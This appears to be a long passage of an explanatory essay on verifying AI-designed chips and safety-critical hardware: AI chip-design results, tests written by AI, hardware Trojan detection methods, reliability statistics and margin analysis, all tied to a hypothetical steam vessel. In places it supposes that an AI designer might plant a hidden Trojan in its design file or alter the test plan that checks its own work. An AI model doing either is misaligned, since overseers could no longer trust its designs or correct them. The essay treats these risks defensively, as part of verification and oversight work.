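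Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports a 14% gain in PPA, a measure that combines power, performance and area, for AMD's upcoming flagship graphics processor. Ferreira also reports that about a year of chip development took under five months, and that OpenAI's models are helping with AMD's new central processors. The 14% gain is for the design and was not measured on a finished product. It is also hard to interpret by itself, because a designer can trade speed for power or area, and the total depends on how each is weighted.

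Jalapeño is further along, because it exists as silicon. It went to tape-out in November 2025, according to Peddie, and OpenAI (2026) announced in June that engineering samples were running in its laboratory at the intended speed and power. OpenAI says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, while *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives about 16 months. The longer figure starts when OpenAI began hiring the team. ServeTheHome (2026), reporting on a talk by Jalapeño's engineers, counts the nine months from the first RTL. Nine months is very fast for a chip like this, but it leaves out much of the early thinking about what the chip should do.

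OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives measurements from the working chip. On three publicly available language models, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output as the Nvidia systems used for comparison, and it finished requests faster. The comparison uses each chip's rated power. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts but drew no more than 550 watts in these tests. Shan and colleagues, who visited the laboratories at OpenAI's invitation and ran their own benchmark suite, also found that it beat the chips they had tested from Nvidia, AMD and Google.

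These results are for the whole chip, which people at OpenAI and its partner Broadcom also helped design, and do not isolate the AI's contribution. OpenAI credits its models with improving the arithmetic circuits, which made room for more computing power, and with shortening the rounds of design and verification. These models must have been earlier than those available now, because the design had gone to the factory by November 2025.

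The measurements also mainly cover speed and power. A chip that runs a large language model properly cannot have many gross faults in its arithmetic. But a language model does billions of calculations for each word, and a slightly wrong result in one of them would probably leave the text unchanged. A fault as rare as the Pentium's could go unnoticed in many such runs. Equivalence checking is better suited to finding it, because a proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones. Measurement is still needed because only it can show that the finished chip is fast enough and stays cool.

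OpenAI was still qualifying Jalapeño for production in August and planned to start using it by the end of 2026, so it had several months with real samples before relying on the chip. If Jalapeño fails in service, the likely result is lost computing time. A fault in the vessel's chip could injure someone, so the approver should want stronger evidence for that chip, even though it is far simpler.

### A processor from a 219-word request

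*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes VerCore, a processor that an AI system from the authors' company, Verkor, designed from scratch. Given a 219-word request, the system produced several versions of the processor within 12 hours, each with a finished layout, without human intervention.

The request was short partly because it specified a processor that follows RISC-V, a much longer public standard that defines the instructions a processor must carry out. The system also had the RISC-V manuals and Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor. The standard already defined how the new circuit had to behave, and Spike could supply the correct result for any program the system ran.

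Design Conductor first wrote a design proposal and had another AI agent review it. It then wrote each RTL module with its own tests and moved on only when the module passed. After combining the modules, it ran test programs on both VerCore and Spike and compared what each wrote to its registers and memory. The programs included CoreMark, a standard speed test. Whenever the two differed, Design Conductor traced the cause, changed the RTL and tried again.

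One such difference appeared at the third register write. Spike had put one number in register 2, and VerCore had put another in register 5. To save time, a processor fetches the next instructions before it has finished the current one. If the current instruction is a jump to another part of the program, the processor has to discard the instructions it has already fetched, but VerCore was carrying them out. A checker reading the RTL could easily miss this, but the comparison showed the exact instruction at which VerCore went wrong.

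This comparison is weaker than an equivalence proof because it covers only the programs that somebody ran. If a fault needs an unusual series of instructions, and none of the test programs contains it, VerCore and Spike will produce matching results every time. Spike also does not model voltages or wire delays. But it has an important advantage over tests that the AI writes from its own reading of the manual, because people wrote Spike before VerCore existed. The AI's misunderstandings therefore did not get into Spike, and the two are less likely to have the same errors.

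Progress toward the speed target depended heavily on measurement. The request asked for a clock rate of 1.6 GHz, and the best version reached 1.48 GHz. The AI sometimes reasoned about RTL as if it ran line by line like ordinary software, and it once expected that removing some lines would make the circuit faster. It corrected these errors using timing reports from the layout tools. The request also limited how many clock cycles the processor could use per instruction, and without that limit the system sometimes produced a much slower processor. A benchmark makes a missing speed requirement easy to notice, but a missing requirement about a stuck pressure sensor may stay hidden until the sensor sticks.

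No factory has made the VerCore that Krishna and colleagues describe. They call its layout ready for tape-out, but they made it with ASAP7, a set of rules and components for an imaginary 7-nanometre process that universities use for research and teaching. Before a factory could make the chip, someone would have to repeat the layout and its timing checks for a real process, and add memory and connections to the outside world. The speed of 1.48 GHz is therefore a calculation. VerCore is good evidence that an AI can take a processor from a request to a layout, but unlike Jalapeño, it has no measurements from silicon to support it.

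Verkor's later version, Design Conductor 2.0, had less to compare its design against. In about 80 hours it designed VerTQ, a circuit that speeds up language models by working on compressed data. Krishna and colleagues knew of no other hardware for the method VerTQ implements. The system used a software version as its reference, but the circuit rounds numbers differently to save space, so the two would not match exactly.

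Each difference then had to be judged as either harmless rounding or a bug. Most were acceptable, but at least one was a real fault, in a unit that calculates exponentials with an approximate formula whose error was too large for some inputs. The system replaced the formula with a more accurate one. When the reference and the design must match exactly, any difference needs investigating, but here somebody has to decide how much difference to allow. If the vessel's chip rounded its pressure readings, an engineer would have to base that limit on the 0.2 bar already allowed for the sensor, and set it before seeing the results.

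The tests of VerTQ were also small. The full simulation handled a text of only 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) because the project had too few servers. Krishna and colleagues give 32,000 tokens as an example of a larger test. The original request also excluded all error handling from the design. That may be fine for an experiment on an FPGA, but Verkor intends VerTQ for devices such as cars, drones and robots, and an engineer who reused the circuit in one of them would need to know about the exclusion.

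The approver of the steam vessel can avoid most of this difficulty. A standard one-chip computer that has been in use for years can read a pressure once a second and costs a few dollars, so the vessel doesn't need a new processor. If the project team insists on its own chip, the AI could start from an existing processor and change as little as possible, so that equivalence checking could cover most of the design. Only the new parts, perhaps the circuits for the sensor and the heater switch, would then depend entirely on new tests and proofs.

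### Testing the test plans

Those fresh tests may also come from an AI, and the usual ways of judging a test plan don't show very well whether it would catch a fault. Engineers often measure coverage, the share of the design that the tests exercise. But a test with excellent coverage could still miss the fault that matters most. It could raise the simulated pressure past 12 bar and exercise every line of the RTL without checking whether the heater switched off.

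A more direct method is to run the plan on designs with known faults. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, set out to do this for security tests written by AI. They took 31 small circuits, each with a security rule to protect, and prepared four faulty variants of each, 124 in total. For example, some variants allowed an action without the required permission, and others lost a protective setting that should have stayed on. They used formal tools to confirm that every variant behaved differently from the correct circuit and from the other three variants. They also made sure that an allowed series of inputs could reveal each fault from outside the circuit, so a good enough test could catch all 124.

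The AI models saw the correct circuit and a description of what it should do, but never the variants. Each model had to write a plan of 4 to 128 steps that set inputs, waited for some clock ticks and stated what the outputs should be. A plan succeeded against a variant if the correct circuit passed and the variant failed. The correct circuit had to pass because otherwise a plan that rejected every circuit would count as catching every fault.

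Xiao and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether explicit security requirements help a model write better tests. They prepared four versions of the instructions, including one with those requirements and another with an ordinary checklist of similar length. Using three models and five repetitions, they made 31 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 1,860 requests. They fixed the scoring rules in advance and allowed no second tries.

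The AI provider's system accepted 1,857 of the 1,860 requests and returned plans in the right format, but only nine of the plans met the rules of the program that was supposed to run them. The experiment was at fault, because the instructions to the models left out the program's rule about how a test may reset the circuit. Xiao and colleagues had tried out the format beforehand with a sample plan, but they had not put the sample through the whole process. When they did so later, it failed.

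The study reported no result for the AI models, so it leaves open how well AI writes security tests. Only nine of the models' plans were valid, which was far too few to compare four sets of instructions. Counting the invalid plans as missed faults would have made the models look almost useless. An earlier attempt had ended after eight requests because the provider's system rejected the format itself.

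It does report results for a simple program that used no AI and followed a fixed, hand-written template. The program caught 36 of the 124 variants with plans of 32 steps, 75 with 64 steps and 78 with 128 steps, so the last doubling found only three more faults. The remaining 46 were all detectable, so the longer plans must have lacked either the right inputs or the right check on the outputs. Running more tests of the same kind would probably not have found many of them.

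The vessel's approver can use this method on a small scale. An engineer makes several copies of the finished RTL and puts one fault from the hazard list in each. In one copy the heater stays on above the cut-off, and in another the chip ignores a disagreement between the thermometer and the pressure sensor. The AI that wrote the test plan should not see these copies. The plan has to pass the original and fail every copy, using the same equipment and settings as the real test. Xiao and colleagues' sample plan would have failed this check immediately.

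The AI that designed the chip should not be able to change the plan afterwards, just as it should not be able to edit the statement of a proof. Wang treats any change to a test as a change to the specification, so someone else has to review it. A ban on all changes would not work, because sometimes the test is wrong.

If a test plan catches every faulty copy, that shows only that it can detect those particular faults. Engineers can only make copies with faults that somebody has thought of, and the tests cover limited inputs for a limited time. A hardware Trojan, an unwanted function that stays inactive in ordinary tests, could pass them all. It might also enter the chip after the last check of the RTL, and then no RTL test could have found it.

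## Looking for hidden functions in chips

A hardware Trojan has a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which then does the harm. In the vessel's chip, the payload might keep the heater on. A Trojan can enter a chip at any stage from specification to manufacturing.

Suppose a single 64-bit value triggers a hidden function. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, such values, so a trillion random tests would have about a 5 in 100 million chance of including the trigger. By comparison, the Pentium's division fault would have turned up about 110 times in a trillion random divisions. Until the trigger occurs, the chip gives the same answers as a good one, so even a very long run of correct answers is little evidence against a Trojan.

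Researchers have developed several other detection methods. Many compare the suspect chip with a trusted reference, which is a chip or design already known to be free of hidden functions.

| Method | What the checker needs | Trusted reference | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the design code | The RTL or the netlist | Often none | Anything that enters at a later stage |
| Running unusual test programs | A working chip and its instruction manual | Correct answers to compare with | Functions that the programs never trigger |
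| Measuring power, timing or magnetic fields | Working chips and sensitive instruments | Usually a trusted chip | Functions too small to stand out from normal variation |
| Imaging the chip's layers | Chips to destroy, and an electron microscope | A trusted design file | Anything already in the design file |

Nearly all the evidence about these methods comes from Trojans that researchers built to test them, so it may not apply to a real attacker's Trojans.

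### Reading the design code

A Trojan is cheapest to find in the RTL, before anyone has paid for masks. Language models can read the RTL directly. In *TrojanWhisper*, Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2024) gave three models 14 small designs, each containing a Trojan. The longest original circuit had 768 lines. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro found every Trojan. The group then rewrote the code without changing what the circuits did, in case the models were recognising examples from their training data. Gemini still found all 14, while GPT-4o found 12. The experiment included no clean designs, so it did not show how often the models would flag a circuit without a Trojan.

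In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale and included clean designs. They started with about 4,000 clean designs and had GPT-4.1 write more than 17,000 versions with Trojans. They ran the code through a language model trained on RTL, then trained a simpler program to recognise Trojans from the model's internal numerical representations of the code. On designs it had not seen, the program found about 99% of the Trojans. GPT-4o found 94% when simply asked whether each design contained one. The program also ranked individual lines by how suspicious they were, usually placing the real Trojan lines in the top 3 to 5%.

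These figures would be worse in practice, because about 80% of the designs contained a Trojan. The published scores imply that both the program and GPT-4o raised false alarms on about 4% of the clean designs. At that rate, engineers checking a chip with 1,000 clean modules would have to investigate about 40 false alarms to find perhaps one Trojan or none. GPT-4.1 also wrote the Trojans for both the training and the tests, so the program may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4.1's style. Detectors may also do worse on circuits unlike those they were trained on, as Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found with five families of benchmark circuits in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*.

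Other programs search the netlist instead of the RTL. The best detector that Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) tested in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* found 69% of the Trojan gates in a standard set of circuits, and about half of its alarms were correct. It raised 4.74 false alarms per 1,000 gates, which would come to nearly 5,000 on a chip with a million gates. In *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026) wrote rules for the ten types of Trojan in a 2025 contest. Their program did almost perfectly on the contest's test circuits and went through 60 netlists in under a minute, but the rules cover only those ten types.

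False alarms matter less when an engineer can test them quickly. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents examine one module of an open chip design from Nvidia. The agents flagged that the module might be passing on requests without checking whether the sender had permission, and wrote tests to find out. In simulation, 30 of the 31 requests reached other parts of the chip without this check. This may be harmless if something else in the complete chip checks permissions.

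### Running unusual test programs

A project that buys a standard one-chip computer for the vessel has no new design to check, and it usually can't read the chip's design code because chip makers seldom share it with customers. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test such processors by running programs on them.

They assumed that a Trojan probably waits for a rare event inside the processor. Processors with the same instruction set share many of these rare events, even if their internal designs differ. So the group simulated an open processor design running ordinary benchmark programs and recorded which internal signals were seldom active. They traced those signals back to the instructions that affect them. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then wrote a program to cause each event. If the program failed to compile, ran for too long or did not cause the event,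 the model received a report of what had gone wrong and tried again.

The group then ran the finished programs on two other processors, Marocchino and PicoRV32. Marocchino has the same instruction set as the original design but works differently inside. PicoRV32 has a similar instruction set, and a language model translated the programs into it. Among events that occurred no more than 5% of the time in ordinary programs, the new programs triggered 253 of 304 on Marocchino (83%) and 86 of 101 on PicoRV32 (85%).

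Some Trojans activate only after a series of events. For these, coverage on Marocchino ranged from about 60% in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100% in the parts that decode them and do arithmetic.

This is a good result for a method that needs neither the chip's design nor a trusted chip. But Hasan and colleagues measured how many events their programs triggered, not how many Trojans a tester would find. After a program sets off a Trojan, the tester still has to notice that the chip did something wrong. To do that, the tester needs the correct result from another source, such as Spike, the simulator that Verkor's AI used to check its processor. If the payload does not affect the result, the comparison will not reveal the Trojan.

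Both target processors also have open designs, so the group could count the events inside the simulations. The buyer of a closed chip could run the same programs but would not know which events they had caused. An event that occurs up to 5% of the time is far more common than one particular 64-bit value, so these programs would probably miss the function in the earlier example. The group expects coverage to fall on chips with features that the open design lacks, such as error correction, and suggests drawing on a wider range of open designs.

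### Measuring power, timing and magnetic fields

A Trojan's circuits use a little electricity even while inactive, and their connections can slow nearby signals slightly. Engineers can therefore look for Trojans by comparing a chip's power use, signal delays or temperature with those of a trusted chip. However, chips of the same design always differ a little, so a Trojan is detectable only if its effect is larger than this variation.

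Trusted chips are often difficult and expensive to get, as Nader Tehrani and colleagues point out. In IC fingerprinting, a method from 2007, engineers measure several chips and then take them apart to confirm that they match the design. The measurements serve as a reference for the chips that are still whole. Engineers therefore don't need a trusted chip in advance, but they still have to trust the design.

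*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a method that can work without a trusted chip. The researchers used a microscope with a diamond sensor to record the magnetic fields of FPGAs, some with a Trojan and some without. A program then grouped the images without labels showing which chips were clean. It could detect Trojans whose trigger took up as little as 0.5% of the logic.

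That is still a fairly large circuit, because 0.5% of a million gates is 5,000. Sorting also fails if every chip in a batch contains the same Trojan, because their images will look alike and the program will have no clean group to compare them with.

### Comparing real chips with their design files

Imaging can reveal much smaller changes. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested imaging on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). Together, the chips contained about 3.4 million standard cells, the small ready-made blocks that make up their logic. Each cell does a simple job, such as combining two signals.

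The researchers split into a red team, which made the changes, and a blue team, which looked for them. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Thorben Moos, who had designed them during doctoral research, altered the design files instead. Each file then differed from its chip in ten random places, as if a factory had changed the chip. In four of those places, the chip appeared to have an extra cell where the file showed only filler, and in the other six it appeared to have a different cell from the one in the file. The blue team did not know where the changes were or exactly what to look for.

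The blue team milled and etched the silicon off the back of each chip to see the cells, which are in the lowest layer. An electron microscope then took thousands of pictures, at 23 to 53 hours per chip. Software joined the pictures, lined them up with the design file and cropped out the image of each cell.

The software used a different test for each kind of change. Where the design file showed filler, the software looked for the bright spots of vias, the tiny vertical connections that working cells have. Elsewhere, it compared each cell with another on the same chip that had the same label in the file, so the blue team needed a trusted design file but not a trusted chip.

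| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 was real. That rate is tolerable because a person could check all 554 flagged cells in a day or two, while nobody could check all 3.4 million cells. Dust or debris affected 161 cells. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip, and suggests working in a clean room with a microscope made for imaging chips.

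The detection rate for replaced cells at 28 nm is uncertain because it is based on only six cells. The changes were also placed at random, which may have made them easier to find than changes made by someone trying to hide them. And 28 nm is an old process in 2026, so the results may be too optimistic for the newest chips. But a steam controller could easily use a 90 nm chip, and the blue team found every change on the 90 nm chip it tested.

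Imaging also destroys the chip, so the vessel's approver would have to image a few chips from a batch and install a different one from the same batch. This works well if every chip in the batch has the same flaw, but a small sample could easily miss a flaw that only a few chips have.

### What followed from the published images

The group released its images, design files and software. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) used them to investigate why detection was worse at 28 nm. A better microscope would solve the problem if poor images were the cause, but it might not if different cells really look the same.

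They combined pictures of up to 50 copies of each type of cell, which removed most of the dust and noise, then compared the types. Their method found all the original changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. All four chips, though, had some types of cell that look identical or almost identical in the images but do different things. The 28 nm chip had the most of these. The original study had found its changes partly because few of them happened to involve such cells.

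Better images of the same kind may therefore not be enough. More elaborate microscopy could reveal differences that these images do not show, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be extremely expensive for a whole chip. As a cheaper precaution, they recommend identifying the lookalike cells in advance and leaving them out of designs that need high security. In their tests, this had a negligible effect on the finished circuit. An approver who plans to have chips imaged should raise this before the layout is final.

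Machine learning might also improve detection, but it needs many examples. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) points out that preparing and imaging even one chip takes a lot of time and money, so a single organisation struggles to collect enough training data. The paper considers federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their images.

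### When the flaw is in the design file

Imaging shows whether the factory made what the design file describes. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was harmless, as did Dorschel and colleagues. This assumption leaves out dishonest employees and compromised design software. It makes sense for a company that trusts its own engineers and worries about an outside factory.

The vessel's approver worries instead about the design file, because an AI wrote it. If the file contains a Trojan, an honest factory will manufacture the Trojan exactly as drawn, and every cell in the images will match the file, even under a better microscope. Even more sensitive power measurements have the same weakness when the reference chip is made from the same file, because that chip contains the Trojan too.

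The approver therefore has to look for the flaw in the RTL or rule it out. For a simple chip, a formal proof can rule out the flaw without anyone finding the trigger. Suppose engineers try to prove that the heater signal is off whenever the pressure reading is at or above the cut-off, whatever the chip has stored and whatever else it receives. If a hidden function turned the heater on at such a pressure in response to one 64-bit value, that statement would be false and no valid proof could exist.

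The statement should cover everything from the pin where the sensor's signal enters the chip to the pin that controls the heater, because the proof does not apply to circuits the statement leaves out. Even then, a Trojan that wears the chip out early might never violate the statement.

Such a proof makes imaging much more useful. Equivalence checking can show that the netlist still behaves like the proved RTL, and other standard tools can compare the netlist with the layout. Images can then show that the factory followed the layout. Without the proof, a chip could pass all of these checks and still do what a malicious designer intended.

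Few owners of a steam vessel would pay for all this. A standard chip from ordinary stock is a reasonable alternative, since its designers could hardly have known that it would control this vessel. The maker keeps the design file secret, so the approver cannot compare the chip with it, but can have engineers run unusual programs on the chip and check the answers. Any remaining doubt is another reason to have a guard that does not depend on that chip.

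## Testing the parts and measuring the margin

Even with a valid proof and a sound chip, engineers don't yet know how the vessel itself behaves. The proof relies on assumptions about how fast the pressure rises and how much heat stays in the metal, and the 20 bar failure pressure is only a calculation. Engineers have to measure these things without running the whole machine until something breaks. They can test its parts, build a smaller version, and use a simulation to work out how the complete system should behave.

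### Testing one part at a time

Most of the vessel's parts are cheap enough to break in testing. An engineer can check the pressure sensor against a better instrument, switch the heater contacts on and off 100,000 times to see whether they weld together, and stretch a strip of the delivered steel until it breaks. The engineer can even burst a spare vessel by pumping cold water into it. Cold water hardly compresses, so it releases little energy when the wall splits, whereas steam at the same pressure would expand violently.

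Testing a part until it fails gives more information than stopping once it passes. A vessel that has held 15 bar might fail at 16 bar or at 30, and testers can find out which only by raising the pressure until it bursts.

The tester also has to know what conditions the part will meet in use. *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*, from the US government laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, describes a rocket flight that measured the vibration some components must survive as they re-enter the atmosphere. Sandia engineers used the data to improve the models that predict this vibration. Without such data, a laboratory could test a part at the wrong frequency and pass it even though it would fail in use.

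Parts that pass separately can still fail together, as in the MIT competition, where a combustor worked by itself but the complete engine seized. The vessel's sensor may be accurate on a cool bench but drift when bolted to hot steel. The heater contacts may pass a separate test but still send an electrical pulse down the sensor cable each time they open. A machine with ten parts has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and nobody tests them all. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse a system's reliability accurately only if few of its components interact, and only in simple ways.

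### What changes with size

A small working model includes the interactions that tests of single parts leave out, but some of those interactions change with size. Suppose engineers build the vessel at half scale, with a radius of 125 mm instead of 250 mm and a wall 1 mm thick instead of 2 mm. The failure pressure depends on the ratio of wall thickness to radius, which is unchanged, so the model should also fail at 20 bar. Engineers can fairly test that calculation by bursting the model.

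A half-size model is a poor test of the heating. It has a quarter of the surface and an eighth of the water, so each litre loses heat about twice as fast. With the full-size heater, the water would warm about eight times as fast. Engineers can fit a smaller heater to make the warm-up realistic, but the water may still cool at the wrong rate.

Flaws don't shrink with the model either. A scratch half a millimetre deep goes through a quarter of the real wall and half of the model's, which makes the model look weaker than the real vessel. But the real vessel has twice the length of weld, so there are more places where a weld defect could occur. If it bursts, it releases about eight times as much energy, so a blast screen that protected people from the model may not protect them from the real vessel.

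### Simulations checked against tests

A simulation can model all the parts together at full size, under conditions that would destroy the hardware. But it includes only the physics that somebody put into it, and it can calculate even that incorrectly, as the designers of Sleipner A found. Engineers therefore check the simulation against a few tests and use it for the many cases they cannot test.

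*The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes one such test, in which Sandia used rockets to drive a truck carrying mock nuclear weapons along a track and into a barrier. It was the second and last full-scale crash test of the design, and the engineers plan to use the data to build a simulation of many other kinds of crash. Putting a real truck through a real impact with a harmless load is often the best compromise available. But a simulation that matches a head-on crash could still be wrong about a blow from the side, because different parts of the truck would take the force.

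An AI that searches for the design with the best simulated result will tend to choose one whose performance the simulation overestimates. Suppose it tries 100 vessel designs that would all really fail at 20 bar, and the simulation's errors vary randomly between designs with a standard deviation of 1 bar. The best-looking design will typically have a simulated failure pressure of about 22.5 bar. This happens even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, and a longer search makes the overestimate larger. Engineers should therefore test the chosen design itself rather than rely on how well the simulation predicted earlier designs.

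### What a run of successes is worth

The calculation that called for 3,000 good starts to support a failure rate below one in 1,000 works for any number of starts, n. If each start has the same chance p of failing, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which n successes in a row would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Thirty successful starts therefore support, at most, a claim that the failure rate is below about 10%. The short formula overestimates the upper limit on the failure rate when there are very few trials, so the table gives exact values.

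| Starts without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These figures hold only if every start resembles real use and the design stays the same. If an AI rewrites the controller after the 29th start, the engineers need a good reason to count any of those starts.

For systems that run continuously, engineers count hours instead of starts. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is no more than one failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, an operator would need three billion hours (about 340,000 years) of operation without a failure to support that claim.

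Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for a way around this. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester watching one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would average 114 years.

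They then considered fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence).

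Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing. One that receives an input every second, as the vessel's controller does, needs 114,000 years. Tests this fast require simulated sensor readings, because real water can't boil and cool in a tenth of a second.

Redundant programs do not solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli imagine several versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably still show no shared failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. So no practical experiment can show that very reliable programs are free of shared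 faults, although one like Knight and Leveson's can show that programs have them.

Littlewood similarly argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that science can justify only fairly modest claims about software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

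Butler and Finelli's calculations use only the software's inputs and outputs. A proof of the vessel's control code is based on the code itself, so it can support a stronger claim than any number of starts. For the steel and the heater, engineers can measure how far the system is from failing instead of counting the starts without a failure.

### Two drops of an AI-assisted vehicle

Aires Tide, a cone-shaped flight test vehicle, combines a scale model, simulations and a very small number of trials. NNSA (2026), the US National Nuclear Security Administration, announced the vehicle in June. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, it is meant to measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would experience in flight.

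Engineers used AI tools to design the internal structure, place components such as sensors, and improve the vehicle's resistance to heat and stress. Sandia's project lead explained in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the AI ran the laboratories' simulations, compared the results and offered the engineers a choice of designs. A 3D printer then made the 11-foot body in less than six days.

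In May 2026, researchers twice dropped an Aires Tide vehicle from a balloon about 32,000 feet above the Utah desert. Sensors on board measured shock and vibration, and NNSA calls both tests successful. The team had also tested the design in wind tunnels. The drops are evidence that an AI-assisted team can quickly turn a design into hardware that flies.

But both vehicles were smaller than the 11-foot version, and Sandia describes one of them as half-scale. The researchers recovered only one of the two. With two successes in two trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. That bound uses only the number of drops and ignores what engineers know from the simulations and wind tunnels.

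The drops also tested very little of the heating. Even without air resistance, an object falling from 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 metres a second, whereas one returning from space enters the atmosphere at several kilometres a second. Heating rises steeply with speed, so the evidence for the AI's choices for coping with heat still comes mostly from simulation. Sandia describes Aires Tide as a demonstration not meant for production, and if a test vehicle fails, its owners mainly lose some data.

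The claims about speed also need careful reading. NNSA describes development as seven times faster than traditional manufacturing, while Sandia gives a development time of five months instead of the usual two years or so, which is about five times faster. Both organisations say it cost a fifteenth as much as the traditional approach. None of these numbers measures whether the design is better or safer.

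### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories behind Aires Tide have a much harder problem assessing the nuclear weapons themselves. The US has carried out no explosive nuclear test since 1992, yet the directors of three national laboratories must report every year on whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether testing needs to resume. In 2001, the laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in 2006 that NNSA had endorsed QMU as its main assessment method.

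The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a review of quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) in 2009. In QMU, experts first list the points at which a system must perform within certain limits to work, which the laboratories call performance gates. For each gate, they estimate the expected performance, the value at which the system would fail, and the uncertainty in both. They base these estimates on simulations, data from old explosive tests, experiments that produce no nuclear explosion, and their own judgement. Then they divide the margin (M), which is the gap between the expected performance and the failure value, by the total uncertainty (U). A ratio close to 1 needs careful investigation, and a much larger one gives some confidence.

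The vessel has one obvious gate, because the pressure must stay below the point at which the wall fails. Suppose the engineers estimate that the wall fails at 20 ± 3 bar and that the pressure in operation peaks at 12 ± 1 bar. Then

M = 20 − 12 = 8 bar, U = 3 + 1 = 4 bar, and M/U = 2.

In the worst case, the wall fails at 17 bar and the pressure reaches 13, which leaves 4 bar to spare. The wall accounts for 3 of the 4 bar of uncertainty, so the engineers would learn more by bursting a few spare vessels than by buying a better pressure sensor. They could also measure the wall every year as it rusts and recalculate the ratio. The National Academies consider this kind of tracking to be the most effective use of the ratio.

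Adding the two uncertainties assumes that both estimates are wrong by the full amount in the direction that reduces the margin. If the errors are random and unrelated, engineers can combine them as √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 bar, which raises the ratio to 2.5. But the errors may be related. If the vessel runs hotter than expected, the pressure rises and the steel weakens, so the margin shrinks from both ends. The National Academies therefore want the method to cover how one gate affects the next, as well as each gate separately.

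### The effect nobody counted

Now suppose the engineers tested the steel's strength only at room temperature, and the steel is a fifth weaker at the vessel's working temperature. In operation, the vessel would fail at about 16 bar, not 20.

| | Wall fails at | Pressure peaks at | M | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from cold tests | 20 ± 3 bar | 12 ± 1 bar | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Estimate after many more cold tests | 20 ± 1 bar | 12 ± 1 bar | 8 | 2 | 4 |
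| Vessel with hot steel | 16 ± 3 bar | 12 ± 1 bar | 4 | 4 | 1 |

With hot steel, the weakest plausible wall fails at 13 bar, which is also the highest plausible pressure. The engineers' documents still give a ratio of 2, because the ± 3 bar covers only the variation they knew about. More cold tests would double the documented ratio without making the vessel any stronger.

Engineers can easily allow for the effect once they know about it. To check that the hot wall can hold 13 bar, they can fill the vessel with cold water and raise the pressure to 13 ÷ 0.8, or a little over 16 bar. Boiler engineers have long made corrections like this. The danger comes from effects that nobody has documented yet, because engineers won't know to correct for them.

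The best-known example is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test the US conducted at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it was about 15 million. They had treated one ingredient as inert, and it reacted. Varying the numbers in their calculation could not have revealed the error, because the calculation left that reaction out. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died later that year.

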